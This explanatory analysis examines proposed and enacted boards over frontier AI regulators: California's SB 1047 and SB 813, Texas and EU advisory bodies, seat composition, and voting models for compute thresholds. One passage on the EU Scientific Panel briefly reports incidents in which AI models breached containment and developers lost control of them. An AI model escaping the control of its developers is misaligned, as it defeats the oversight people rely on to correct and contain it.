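# Boards Over a State Frontier AI Regulator: Membership, Appointment and Conflicts Between Industry and Open-Source Members

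## The boards California proposed and what became of them

A board over a frontier AI regulator is a small group of appointees who supervise the state agency that oversees the most capable AI models, or who must approve that agency's rules before they take effect. California legislators came closest to creating one with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that reserved one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. They tried a looser version in SB 813, which at the start of 2026 would have created a commission on AI standards and safety. The bill's author removed the commission about two weeks before Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. Neither body ever met, so the only evidence of how such a board would behave is the bill texts and the record of boards in other fields.

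### Frontier models and what a regulator would do with them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it by running huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and changing those numbers until the output improves. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have usually defined frontier models by the resources used to train them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

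When training ends, the developer decides who gets the model's weights. A closed developer keeps them on its own machines and sells access to the model. An open-weight developer publishes them, and anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify the model. The choice matters to a regulator because it affects how much control the developer has after release. If a closed model turns out to help people build weapons, the company can change it or withdraw it for every customer at once. An open-weight developer can't do this because other people already have copies, which they can fine-tune until the model stops refusing dangerous requests. But open weights also let researchers and small firms study and adapt a model without asking its developer's permission.

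SB 1047 made some allowance for open-source developers. Developers had to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies under their own control, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch." But the bill kept a harder duty. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," which covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Developers had to consider modified copies as well as the original. A closed developer could meet that duty partly by policing its own service from day to day, while an open-weight developer had to meet it in advance for everyone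 who might download the model. The two groups therefore had good reason to want different things from whoever wrote the detailed rules.

The June 2024 version of the bill describes most fully what a state regulator would have done. Developers would have sent a new office, the Frontier Model Division, their written safety protocols, a yearly certification of compliance, and a report within 72 hours of learning about a safety incident such as the theft of a model's weights. The division would have reviewed the certifications, published anonymized safety reports, charged fees to cover its costs, and accredited the private auditors whose certificates developers would need from 2028. It would also have reset the computing thresholds by January 2027 and every year after. It would have had no power to license models or sue anyone. The attorney general would have brought the cases, with the division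 advising on possible violations.

Setting the thresholds had the widest reach of all this work, because a developer below them had almost no duties to the state under the bill. But the regulator could change only the number of operations. The bill itself set the $100 million minimum, which only the legislature could change.

### SB 1047: a division, then a board, then a board without a division

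Senator Scott Wiener's bill, as passed by the Senate 32 to 1, would have created a Frontier Model Division but no board. The Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which heard the bill on June 18, 2024, amended it to put the division under the direct supervision of a five-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency. The governor would appoint three members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one member, with no stated qualification. The governor would also appoint an executive director, subject to Senate confirmation, to carry out the board's duties.

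The committee gave a general reason for adding a board. It listed the board, along with third-party audits and the power to update the thresholds, among changes meant to "clarify and strengthen" the bill, and presented the result as a framework for effective oversight. It also recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working on the board's structure and responsibilities, so even the board's designers regarded the June version as unfinished. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that those companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." That is a fair argument for outside supervision, but it is also a reason to question giving the industry a seat on the supervisory board.

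The June version of the bill gave the open-source community a second channel of influence by requiring the division to appoint and consult an advisory committee on open-source AI. The legislative committee's summary of the bill lists no equivalent body for closed developers.

Two months later Wiener amended the bill to abolish the Frontier Model Division. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this came after stakeholders "worried about excessive institutional overhead." The fund was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill. The Government Operations Agency itself would take over the division's work of updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Developers would send their compliance statements to the attorney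 general. The amendments kept the board and expanded it from five members to nine, adding expertise in weapons of mass destruction, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety.

Calvin gave a reason for abolishing the division but not for setting the board at nine members. The two changes conflict, since people who disliked overhead got rid of the office with the staff but kept and enlarged the board above it. That left an existing agency with many other responsibilities to write a few AI rules a year, which needed the board's approval before they took effect. However, the new seats partly matched the board to the harms in the bill, whereas the June board could have had five members who knew nothing about pathogens or power grids.

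The same August package settled a question important to open-weight developers by permanently writing the $10 million fine-tuning floor into the statute, so that no agency could lower it. Anyone who spent less than that adapting someone else's model would never count as a developer, whatever the board thought. Much of the open-source community's protection thus came from the statute, and its seat on the board added to that protection.

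The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, quoted in a later Senate committee analysis, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. The board could not have resolved that objection, whoever its members were, because it had a say over the operations threshold but not over the cost floor that kept smaller models out of the law.

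### SB 53: frontier regulation with no board

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. Legislators created no board to supervise the state's work under the act, which they divided between two existing offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and may adopt regulations about that reporting. The Department of Technology advises the legislature on whether the law's definitions need updating.

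That last arrangement removes much of the case for a board. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the law's scope by regulation, and legislators wanted somebody to check the agency. Under SB 53, the agency only makes a recommendation and the legislature decides, so a board would have far less delegated power to oversee.

### SB 813: a commission that came and went

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. A month later he replaced the text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private organizations that would certify AI models. Developers of certified models would get legal protection in injury lawsuits. A Senate committee held that version in May 2025. The amendments of January 5, 2026 added the commission, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects every version of the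 bill. The amended bill gave the commission eight members, six chosen by the governor, and barred all of them from working for AI developers.

McNerney reversed that in the amended text of June 16, 2026, which described a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Two seats were reserved for businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The other five would go to an academic with experience in AI safety research, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers' interests, the president of the state accountancy board, and the attorney general. The commission's job also differed from the 2024 board's. It would write voluntary standards for people who audit AI systems of all kinds, including frontier models, and no developer would have to undergo an audit.

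The governor would have appointed five of the seven. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill on condition of changes, objected that no single branch of government should hold that much influence over the commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 813* (2026), reported that McNerney agreed to give one appointment each to the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. The text of July 2 made that change, and it also swapped the accountancy board's president for a practicing accountant of the governor's choosing, which left the governor with four seats. (An Assembly fiscal analysis in August still counted five, but the bill's own text has four.)

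Supporters wanted a permanent institution that could keep up with the technology. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, had already recommended a central council for the government's own use of AI, and it backed SB 813. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. It pointed to established standards organizations, which bring in thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber's objection is reasonable for SB 813, which covered AI in general, but weaker against a board confined to frontier models and a short list of catastrophic harms. Even for that narrower job, the nine seats proposed in 2024 covered the necessary expertise better than five.

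The other problem was cost, which the Assembly Appropriations Committee, hearing the bill on August 5, 2026, put at an unknown ongoing amount, "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars." The state would have needed outside AI experts, staff to run the meetings, and more staff to take each standard through formal rulemaking. The commission would have been housed in the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which had existed only since July 1. The Department of Technology also complained of duplication, because it already had duties under SB 53 and expected two state bodies to consult the same people and then issue competing recommendations.

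The Appropriations Committee nonetheless approved the bill on August 13 with the commission still in it. On August 24, 2026, amendments from McNerney's side removed the commission and gave its remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records them as "author's amendments," and the floor analyses that legislative staff wrote afterward give no reason for the change. Cost and overlap with SB 53 are the most likely reasons, because both were on the record less than three weeks earlier, but this is an inference from timing.

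What remained of the bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate without a dissenting vote. Newsom approved it on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations," which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The agency must convene working groups for advice, but no standing board supervises the process.

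### The commission California did create

One new technology commission did become law that month, but it deals with the safety of minors online and has no authority over frontier models. AB 1709 prohibits online platforms from offering addictive features, such as autoplay and certain personalized feeds, to users under 16, and establishes an e-Safety Advisory Commission. According to the statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), the commission has seven members, sits within the Department of Justice for administrative purposes only, and gives nonbinding advice.

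From June until the August 24 amendments, SB 813 contained a clause to avoid duplicate commissions. If AB 1709 passed and created its own body, that body would take over the AI standards work and the AI commission would never form. Newsom signed AB 1709 on September 10, one day after SB 813. Had the clause survived, standards for AI auditors would have been written by a group whose required areas of expertise include pediatrics, adolescent psychology and school education, and whose required technology expertise is in platform design, online safety and age checks. Legislators had treated the two commissions as interchangeable, which suggests that they were thinking more about the number of state bodies than about who would sit on them.

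The table lists the seats on both versions of SB 1047's board and on the two commissions of 2026 by appointing authority (the official or body that fills each seat).

| Appointing authority | SB 1047 board, June 2024 (5 seats) | SB 1047 board, August 2024 (9 seats) | SB 813 commission, June 16, 2026 (7 seats) | AB 1709 commission, as enacted (7 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Open-source community; AI industry; academia (all with Senate confirmation) | Open-source community; AI industry; expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; expert in AI safety; expert in cybersecurity of critical infrastructure (all with Senate confirmation) | Business with more than 100 workers; business with fewer than 100 workers; academic AI safety researcher; civil society; workers' interests | Four members |
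| Speaker of the Assembly | One member | Two academics with AI expertise | None (one from July 2) | One member |
| Senate | One member, through the Rules Committee | Two members, through the Rules Committee | None (one from July 2, through the Rules Committee) | One member, through the President pro Tempore |
| Attorney general | None | None | Sits in person or sends a designee | One member |
| Seat attached to another office | None | None | President of the Board of Accountancy or a designee (until July 2) | None |

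The governor fills a majority of the seats in all four designs. In the nine-member board and in AB 1709, that majority is so narrow that one vacancy or one independent-minded appointee would erase it.

Only the 2024 bill includes a seat for the open-source community. In 2026 McNerney instead divided the industry by headcount, which is a poor way to ensure that both open-weight and closed developers are heard, because a company of any size may publish its weights or keep them private. Under SB 813 the governor could have filled both business seats with closed developers, or with companies that use AI but have never trained a model.

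### Other states

California has no board over a frontier AI regulator today. Illinois, the other state whose law California's legislative staff examined in detail, enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and largely mirrors SB 53, but adds a major requirement that those developers hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the audit reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no board in its account of the Illinois law and names none in any other state, but this does not prove that none exists.

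Congress may take the same approach as Illinois. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would have a federal center license independent verification organizations and require large frontier developers to retain one to check their compliance. Legislators in Sacramento, Springfield and Washington have lately focused on who may audit the developers, and their bills no longer address who should supervise the regulator.

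## What a board may decide: advising, approving and governing

Wiener's August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 abolished the Frontier Model Division, leaving the board with no staff to supervise. The board kept its seats for open-source and industry members, but it could now only approve or refuse what the Government Operations Agency wrote.

An advisory board makes nonbinding recommendations. With an approving board, an agency writes the rules, but they take effect only if the board consents. A governing board adopts the rules itself and directs the agency's staff, as the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency does. SB 1047's board was close to a governing board in June and was an approving board by August.

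A member's influence depends on the type of board. On an advisory board, it comes from being persuasive or well known. One respected biosecurity expert may sway the regulator more than eight colleagues who disagree, because the regulator doesn't have to count votes. An approving board decides by vote, so the member in the middle of the range of opinion usually determines what passes. Members of a governing board can also initiate work, such as a study or a new rule. An open-source developer who thinks a fine-tuning rule is too strict can argue against it on an advisory board, help vote it down on an approving board, or propose a different one on a governing board.

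### What needed the board's consent under SB 1047

Section 11547.6, which the bill would have added to California's Government Code, required the agency to issue computing thresholds, binding audit requirements and safety guidance each year. None of these could take effect until the board approved them. The agency also had to take account of input from industry and the open-source community when it wrote the thresholds and audit requirements, so both groups could influence a draft before the board voted.

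The section set no voting rule or deadline for the board and did not require it to explain a refusal. It also gave the board no power to amend a draft or propose its own, so drafting was left to the agency.

The attorney general could sue developers without the board's consent, and the board had no formal way to stop a lawsuit. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation.

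The effect of a refusal depended on the reversion point, the rule that stays in force if the board refuses a proposal. For the thresholds, the reversion point was 10^26 operations for a new model and 3 × 10^25 for a fine-tuned one, which the bill kept in place until the agency adopted a regulation.

The reversion point was vaguer for audits. Developers had to hire an auditor every year from January 2026, a year before the agency's first audit requirements were due. Without those requirements, auditors had only to follow "best practices for auditors." If the board had rejected the agency's draft, audits would have continued under that loose standard. Members who wanted lenient audits could therefore get them by voting no, while anyone who wanted fairly strict audits had reason to accept requirements even stricter than they liked.

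If the board had refused to approve the guidance, developers would still have owed a duty of reasonable care, and a court could have decided whether they had met it. They would have had federal guidance and industry practice to go by, but less help from the state. This might have hurt open-weight developers most, since it is hard to know what reasonable care requires of someone who releases a model that strangers can modify. The open-source member might therefore have done better to approve the agency's guidance even if they disliked it.

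### How the default threshold shapes the vote

The thresholds are the easiest of these rules to analyze because they are numbers. In 1978 the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal published a model of officials who put spending proposals to voters. Only the officials can make a proposal, and the voters can only accept or refuse it. If they refuse, a fallback called the reversion point applies. An agency that needs a board's approval is in much the same position as those officials.

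The model can be applied to SB 1047 by measuring each threshold by its exponent, so that 10^26 operations becomes 26. This assumes that each board member has a preferred threshold and likes others less the further they are from it on this scale, and that the board decides by simple majority, so five of the nine members must agree. The median member, who has four colleagues on either side, then decides the vote. If the median member accepts a cut in the threshold, the four who want a lower one will too.

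Suppose the median member prefers a threshold of 25.7, which is about 5 × 10^25 operations. The existing threshold of 26 is 0.3 higher, so the median member will accept any proposal within 0.3 of 25.7, and the board will pass anything from 25.4 to 26.

Now suppose that the agency's officials want 25, a tenth of the existing threshold. The board would refuse, because 25 is 0.7 from the median member's preference and the existing rule is only 0.3 away. The agency therefore proposes 25.4, or about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is also 0.3 away. The median member is indifferent between this proposal and the existing rule, and in the model, an indifferent member votes yes. A proposal slightly above 25.4 would make that vote certain. The median member, who wanted to halve the threshold, approves a cut of three quarters.

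If the reversion point is r and the median member prefers a lower threshold m, the board will reject any threshold below 2m − r. An agency that prefers a threshold within the range the board will accept gets it.

The same nine people would produce different results on other kinds of board. If the board only advises, the agency can adopt 25 unless the members change its officials' minds. If the board governs, it adopts 25.7, the median member's preference, because that beats any alternative in a majority vote. The table repeats the calculation for other medians, assuming that the agency wants 25, the board's advice doesn't persuade it, and the reversion point is 26.

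| Median member's preference | Threshold with an advisory board | Threshold with an approving board | Threshold with a governing board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 | 25 | 25 | 25.5 |
| 25.7 | 25 | 25.4 | 25.7 |
| 25.9 | 25 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
| 26.2 | 25 | 26 (no change) | 26.2 |

When the median moves from 25.7 to 25.9, the governing board's threshold rises by 0.2 but the approving board's rises by 0.4, because a median member who is closer to the existing rule has less to gain from any change and will accept only a smaller one. A single new appointee can shift the median this far if the next member above the median prefers 25.9. Replacing one member can therefore change the threshold more under an approving board than under a governing board, even though the approving board has less power.

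The agency cannot lower the threshold if the median member prefers 26 or more. A median member who prefers exactly 26 would reject any change. One who prefers 26.2 would accept anything from 26 to 26.4, but officials who want 25 have no reason to propose a number in that range, so the threshold stays at 10^26. The agency's duty to issue an update every year would not break this deadlock, because the bill did not require the board to approve one. Industry and open-source members who opposed a lower threshold could therefore have blocked it with three more votes, without proposing a plan of their own.

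These results depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. For example, if approval took six votes instead of five, the member with the sixth-lowest preference would decide. If that member preferred 25.9, the agency could get no lower than 25.8.

The choice of scale matters even more. If members judged distance in plain operations instead of powers of ten, the existing threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations above the median member's preference. Almost any lower threshold would then be closer to that preference, including the agency's preferred 10^25. Members would probably have used powers of ten, as AI researchers and legislators normally do when comparing training runs, but the board never met, so this is a guess.

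The model also allows the agency only one proposal. In practice, the members could reject 25.4 and say they would approve 25.7. The agency, facing a legal deadline, might well agree to something in between.

The board's first approval could have been hard to reverse. The statutory threshold of 10^26 applied only until the agency adopted a regulation. After that, on the most natural reading of the bill, the latest regulation would stay in force whenever the board refused a new one. If the board had approved a threshold of 10^25.4, later members who wanted 10^26 could have refused further cuts, but they could not have restored the old threshold unless the agency proposed it.

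The example also overstates what the agency could gain from a cut. A new model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, a floor that the statute fixed and adjusted only for inflation. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, training a model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations would cost about $25 million, and the cut would bring no new models under the law even if the board approved it. The cut would have its full effect if 10^26 operations cost about $400 million. As computing got cheaper, $100 million would buy more operations, so the cost floor would exempt larger and larger models.

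The floor did not stop the agency from raising the threshold. If the agency had raised it to 10^26.5 operations, the law would not have covered any new model trained with between 10^26 and about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, however much it cost. The board's consent was probably more useful as a check on loosening the law than on tightening it.

### Boards that can only advise

An advisory board cannot gain leverage by withholding its agreement, because the regulator can act without it. Its influence depends on whether it can raise subjects uninvited and whether anyone has to respond to its advice.

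California's e-Safety Advisory Commission, which AB 1709 established in September 2026 to advise on children's online safety, has almost no formal power. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, it is "purely advisory" and no state agency has to respond to its advice. The attorney general can change by regulation which platforms the act covers, and the commission may only comment. SB 1047 made that kind of power over a law's scope subject to a board's consent. The commission must report every year to the legislature and the governor, and its seven members will serve without pay. The act has no urgency clause, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the commission has no record to judge yet.

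Texas legislators created a different sort of advisory body in HB 149, a 2025 law. The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has seven members: three appointed by the governor, two by the lieutenant governor and two by the speaker of the house. It may hire its own director and staff. Its duties, listed in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, include evaluating possible regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation in its own favor. The legislature gave "undue influence by technology companies" and disproportionate burdens on smaller innovators as examples.

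But the council may not issue binding rules or guidance, or override a state agency. If its members concluded that a large AI company had captured a regulator, they could publish a report and recommend a change in the law, but they would have to wait for the legislature to act.

It is unclear whether the council has any members yet. There seems to have been no public announcement of appointments by early December 2026, and no sign that the council has had any influence. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott appointed eight people to the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board, a separate Texas body with a similar name (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board*, 2025).

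Texas explicitly ruled out binding guidance, which avoided an argument that California had over the voluntary audit standards in SB 813. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not say whether the standards would serve as advice, de facto benchmarks or conditions for complying with other laws. The bill did rule out liability solely for failing to meet a standard, but the Chamber still had a point, because a judge or a later legislature could treat a state commission's standard as the measure of good practice. The commission would then have written something close to a rule without anyone's approval.

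### The European Union's forum and panel

The European Union has two advisory bodies under its AI Act, and they are more active than either American one. Both advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission appointed their members on June 1, 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It put representatives of companies and civil society on an Advisory Forum and independent experts on a Scientific Panel, whereas SB 1047 would have put both groups on one board.

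The European Commission selected 174 members for the forum from more than 700 applications, and five European agencies and standards organizations also have permanent seats. The rules in the Commission's *Article 67* require a balance between commercial and noncommercial interests, and between smaller and larger companies within the commercial group, but have no separate category for open-source developers. The forum prepares opinions at the request of the Commission or the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The forum is a weak check on the regulator because the Commission can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it.

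The forum has met twice. In November its members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from the digital-rights group CDT Europe and one from a Portuguese data analytics company, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. They also discussed AI agents and AI companions in small groups. The Commission mentions no formal opinion, though it would be early to expect one.

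The Scientific Panel has 60 members. The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as a member. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. An industry member like the one in SB 1047 could not join while working for a frontier developer.

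The panel's members may also decide for themselves to prepare a "qualified alert," a formal warning to the AI Office. Article 90 of the act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, lets them send one if they have reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union or meets the act's conditions for having systemic risk.

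Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, such as demanding information from the developer, or to close the alert. If the office first asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer.

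The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if just a third of its members, or 20, agree. The AI Office may refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give the panel its reasons. The regulation does not require the office to give reasons when it closes an alert, which is odd because an alert is more serious and needs more votes.

The panel can make the AI Office consider, within a fixed time, a danger that the office might prefer to leave alone. But it has no veto. The office can write its guidance and open its cases without the panel's consent, and it helps run the panel's secretariat. By contrast, SB 1047's board could stop the agency's rules but had no formal way to make the agency or the attorney general look at a particular model.

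There is already some evidence that the panel has influence. It held a special meeting on October 9, 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked both companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

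The Commission does not say which questions came from the panel, and the office's own staff might have asked the same ones. It also mentions no qualified alert. The panel seems to have worked so far through ordinary consultation with an office that wanted its help, and its formal powers have not yet been tested against an unwilling one.

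## Members chosen for expertise and members chosen to represent an interest

A legislature can fill a board with expert members, whom it picks for their knowledge and expects to judge independently, or with representative members, who speak for a group with a stake in the decision. A union representative's job is to argue for workers, but a weapons expert who votes however the biotechnology industry wants has failed to judge independently.

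US officials have used this distinction for decades under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which governs committees of outsiders who advise federal agencies. The act does not bind state boards, but it supplies the clearest definitions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), an agency can appoint an outsider as a "special government employee," who works for the government for at most 130 days in any 365. These members must use their own best judgment, disclose their finances and deliberate free from conflicts of interest. A representative is not a government employee and speaks for an outside organization or a recognizable group, such as an industry sector or labor unions. Agencies expect representatives to be biased and do not review them for conflicts of interest, because the conflict statutes cover only government employees.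 A few members also sit ex officio, because they hold another federal office.

Agencies can easily avoid conflict reviews by calling an expert a representative. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found in 2004 that some agencies had done this by appointing people as "representatives" of their fields of expertise. Federal ethics officials agreed that the practice was wrong. Four years later, GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* reported that some agencies might still be doing it, even after new guidance.

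### What a balanced board is

FACA requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and in terms of the work it has to do. The National Academies' *Science and Technology in the National Interest* (2005) explains that, for committees Congress creates, the act also calls for some assurance that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest will improperly influence the advice. An agency that sets up a committee on its own authority must write a plan naming the categories from which it will draw members, while the balance of a committee that Congress creates depends largely on the seats listed in the statute. Likewise, the main guarantee of balance in California's SB 1047 and SB 813 was each bill's list of seats.

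Judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the federal rule. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, a 1989 case about a food-safety committee, Judge Laurence Silberman thought the law left the choice of members to the agency. A colleague replied that neither the law nor earlier cases supported that reading.

A more recent case concerned expertise. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the federal government's vaccine advisory committee and appointed new ones. A federal judge ruled in March 2026 that the new committee was not fairly balanced. Only about six of its 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, in the public-health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist (2026). On that reading, a committee can be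 unbalanced because its members don't know enough, whatever their opinions. The ruling may not last. At an October hearing, one appeals judge could not tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

A balanced board can help legislators keep the interests that shaped a law involved while an agency carries it out. The political scientists Steven Balla and John Wright argued in 2001 that Congress can use advisory committees this way. They studied appointments to the National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which advises the Environmental Protection Agency, and found that its membership broadly reflected the interests active in the legislative debate. This is some evidence that a legislature can preserve a political bargain through a board's membership. But a group too weak or disorganized to lobby for the original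 law may then be missing from the board as well.

Experts have interests and opinions too. Brown (2008), in *Fairly Balanced*, found that officials apply a double standard under FACA, assessing experts by professional competence and representatives by political interest. On a frontier AI board, that approach would overlook major disagreements among experts. One AI safety researcher may think publishing the weights of a powerful model is reckless, while another may think outside research depends on it. Both would qualify for the same expert seat in SB 1047, and the choice between them could matter as much as who held the industry seat.

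### Sorting the California seats

The table sorts the seats on SB 1047's final board and on SB 813's commission as it stood in July 2026.

| Kind of seat | SB 1047 board, August 2024 | SB 813 commission, July 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Weapons of mass destruction; AI safety; cybersecurity of critical infrastructure; two academics with AI expertise | Academic AI safety researcher |
| Representative | None for certain | Civil society; workers' interests |
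| Ambiguous | AI industry; open-source community | Larger business; smaller business; accountant |
| No stated qualification | Two Senate Rules Committee appointees | None |
| Attached to another office | None | Attorney general |

Experts would have held five of the nine seats on SB 1047's board. One of the seven seats on SB 813's commission was clearly for an expert, which is odd for a body whose only job was to write technical standards.

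"A member of the artificial intelligence industry" is ambiguous because it describes where a member works but not what they are supposed to do on the board. The phrase could cover an executive at a frontier developer, an engineer at a chip company, the head of a trade association or the founder of a startup that builds on other companies' models. Some of these people would want opposite things from the regulator.

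The final text of California's SB 1047 pushed the industry seat toward expertise rather than representation. It required every member to be "free of direct and indirect external influence" and forbade members to seek or take instructions from anyone. A trade association's delegate who voted as the association directed would have broken that rule. Members also could not hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have ruled out most people now working at a frontier developer. Yet legislators could have asked for an expert in training frontier models, just as they asked for an expert in cybersecurity, if they had wanted only technical knowledge. They probably wanted the industry to feel represented, but their independence rules stopped the member from representing it. The open-source seat has the same problem and a harder one, which is deciding who belongs to the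 open-source community.

SB 813 leaned toward members chosen to represent an interest. It called for "a representative" from a business that develops or deploys AI, and its membership section set no duty of independence. But an employee of one company represents that company, and it is unclear whether the member was also supposed to speak for every other business of similar size.

The accountant's seat combined expertise and representation. In the text published by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this member would represent the accounting and auditing profession and have experience providing assurance services for AI. That is close to what GAO had warned against. Accountants also stood to earn fees from AI audits, so the member advising on how to audit would have come from a profession with a financial interest in that advice.

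The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 4103* (2026) proposed a different mix for a commission to study the state government's own use of AI, with ten voting members and six nonvoting officials. Three voting seats were for experts in AI technology, data security, and energy and natural resources. Five were for representatives of public employees; labor, trade or professional organizations; Oregon's nine recognized tribes; communities especially vulnerable to algorithmic bias; and public safety. Another was for a university member who had to represent public colleges and also know about AI, and the last was for someone with a communication disorder who had used AI.

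The bill reserved no seat for AI companies, although a company employee might have qualified as the AI expert, and a trade association could have sought the seat shared with labor. The omission makes sense because the commission would have studied the government's conduct instead of regulating developers. A joint committee endorsed the bill on February 20 and sent it to the legislature's budget committee (McSpaden, *HB 4103 A Staff Measure Summary*, 2026), where it died when the session ended on March 6 (LegiScan, *OR HB4103*, 2026).

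### The argument for an industry seat

The main argument for seating the AI industry on a board is that industry members would bring knowledge to the regulator. The argument works only if the regulator lacks knowledge it needs, the industry has that knowledge, a member from the industry will share it candidly, and hearings or working groups would not provide it as well.

The easiest claim to accept is that the regulator lacks knowledge. SB 1047 required the Government Operations Agency to consider how much computing power had been used to train models reasonably likely to cause critical harm, and to write binding rules for auditors. Few state officials have trained or audited such a model. Hiring people who have is expensive, and Wiener's August amendments had just abolished the office that would have employed them. Outside help was scarce too. The California Chamber of Commerce and three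 technology trade groups told legislators, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent." They were opposing an auditing bill, so they had a reason to understate the field's size, but the committee's staff also thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors.

AI companies know things nobody else does, such as which safeguards fail in practice and what a training run costs. But one industry member brings only one person's knowledge to the board. An engineer from a closed developer may know a great deal about monitoring customers and very little about releasing weights. In 2026, the Chamber objected to SB 813 on the grounds that seven people were too few to cover every use of AI. By that reasoning, a single industry member is also too few. The committee's staff took the objection seriously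 and suggested either more staff or working groups that would draft individual standards for the commission.

On a board that deals only with frontier models, a member may need just enough expertise to recognize an unworkable rule and know whom to call about it. One experienced engineer could probably do that, at least for a few years after leaving a developer.

The argument is weakest in assuming that industry members will be candid. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2024 analysis opened with a letter from current and former AI company employees, who complained that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks. An industry member might be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and even a member who was free to talk might share only the facts that favored looser rules.

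In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert with a known bias can tell a decision-maker who cannot check the expert's claims. Suppose models become dangerous at some level of training computation between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, with every exponent in that range equally likely. The board wants to set the threshold at the danger level. The industry member knows that level but always wants the threshold's exponent to be 0.1 higher, which allows about 26% more operations.

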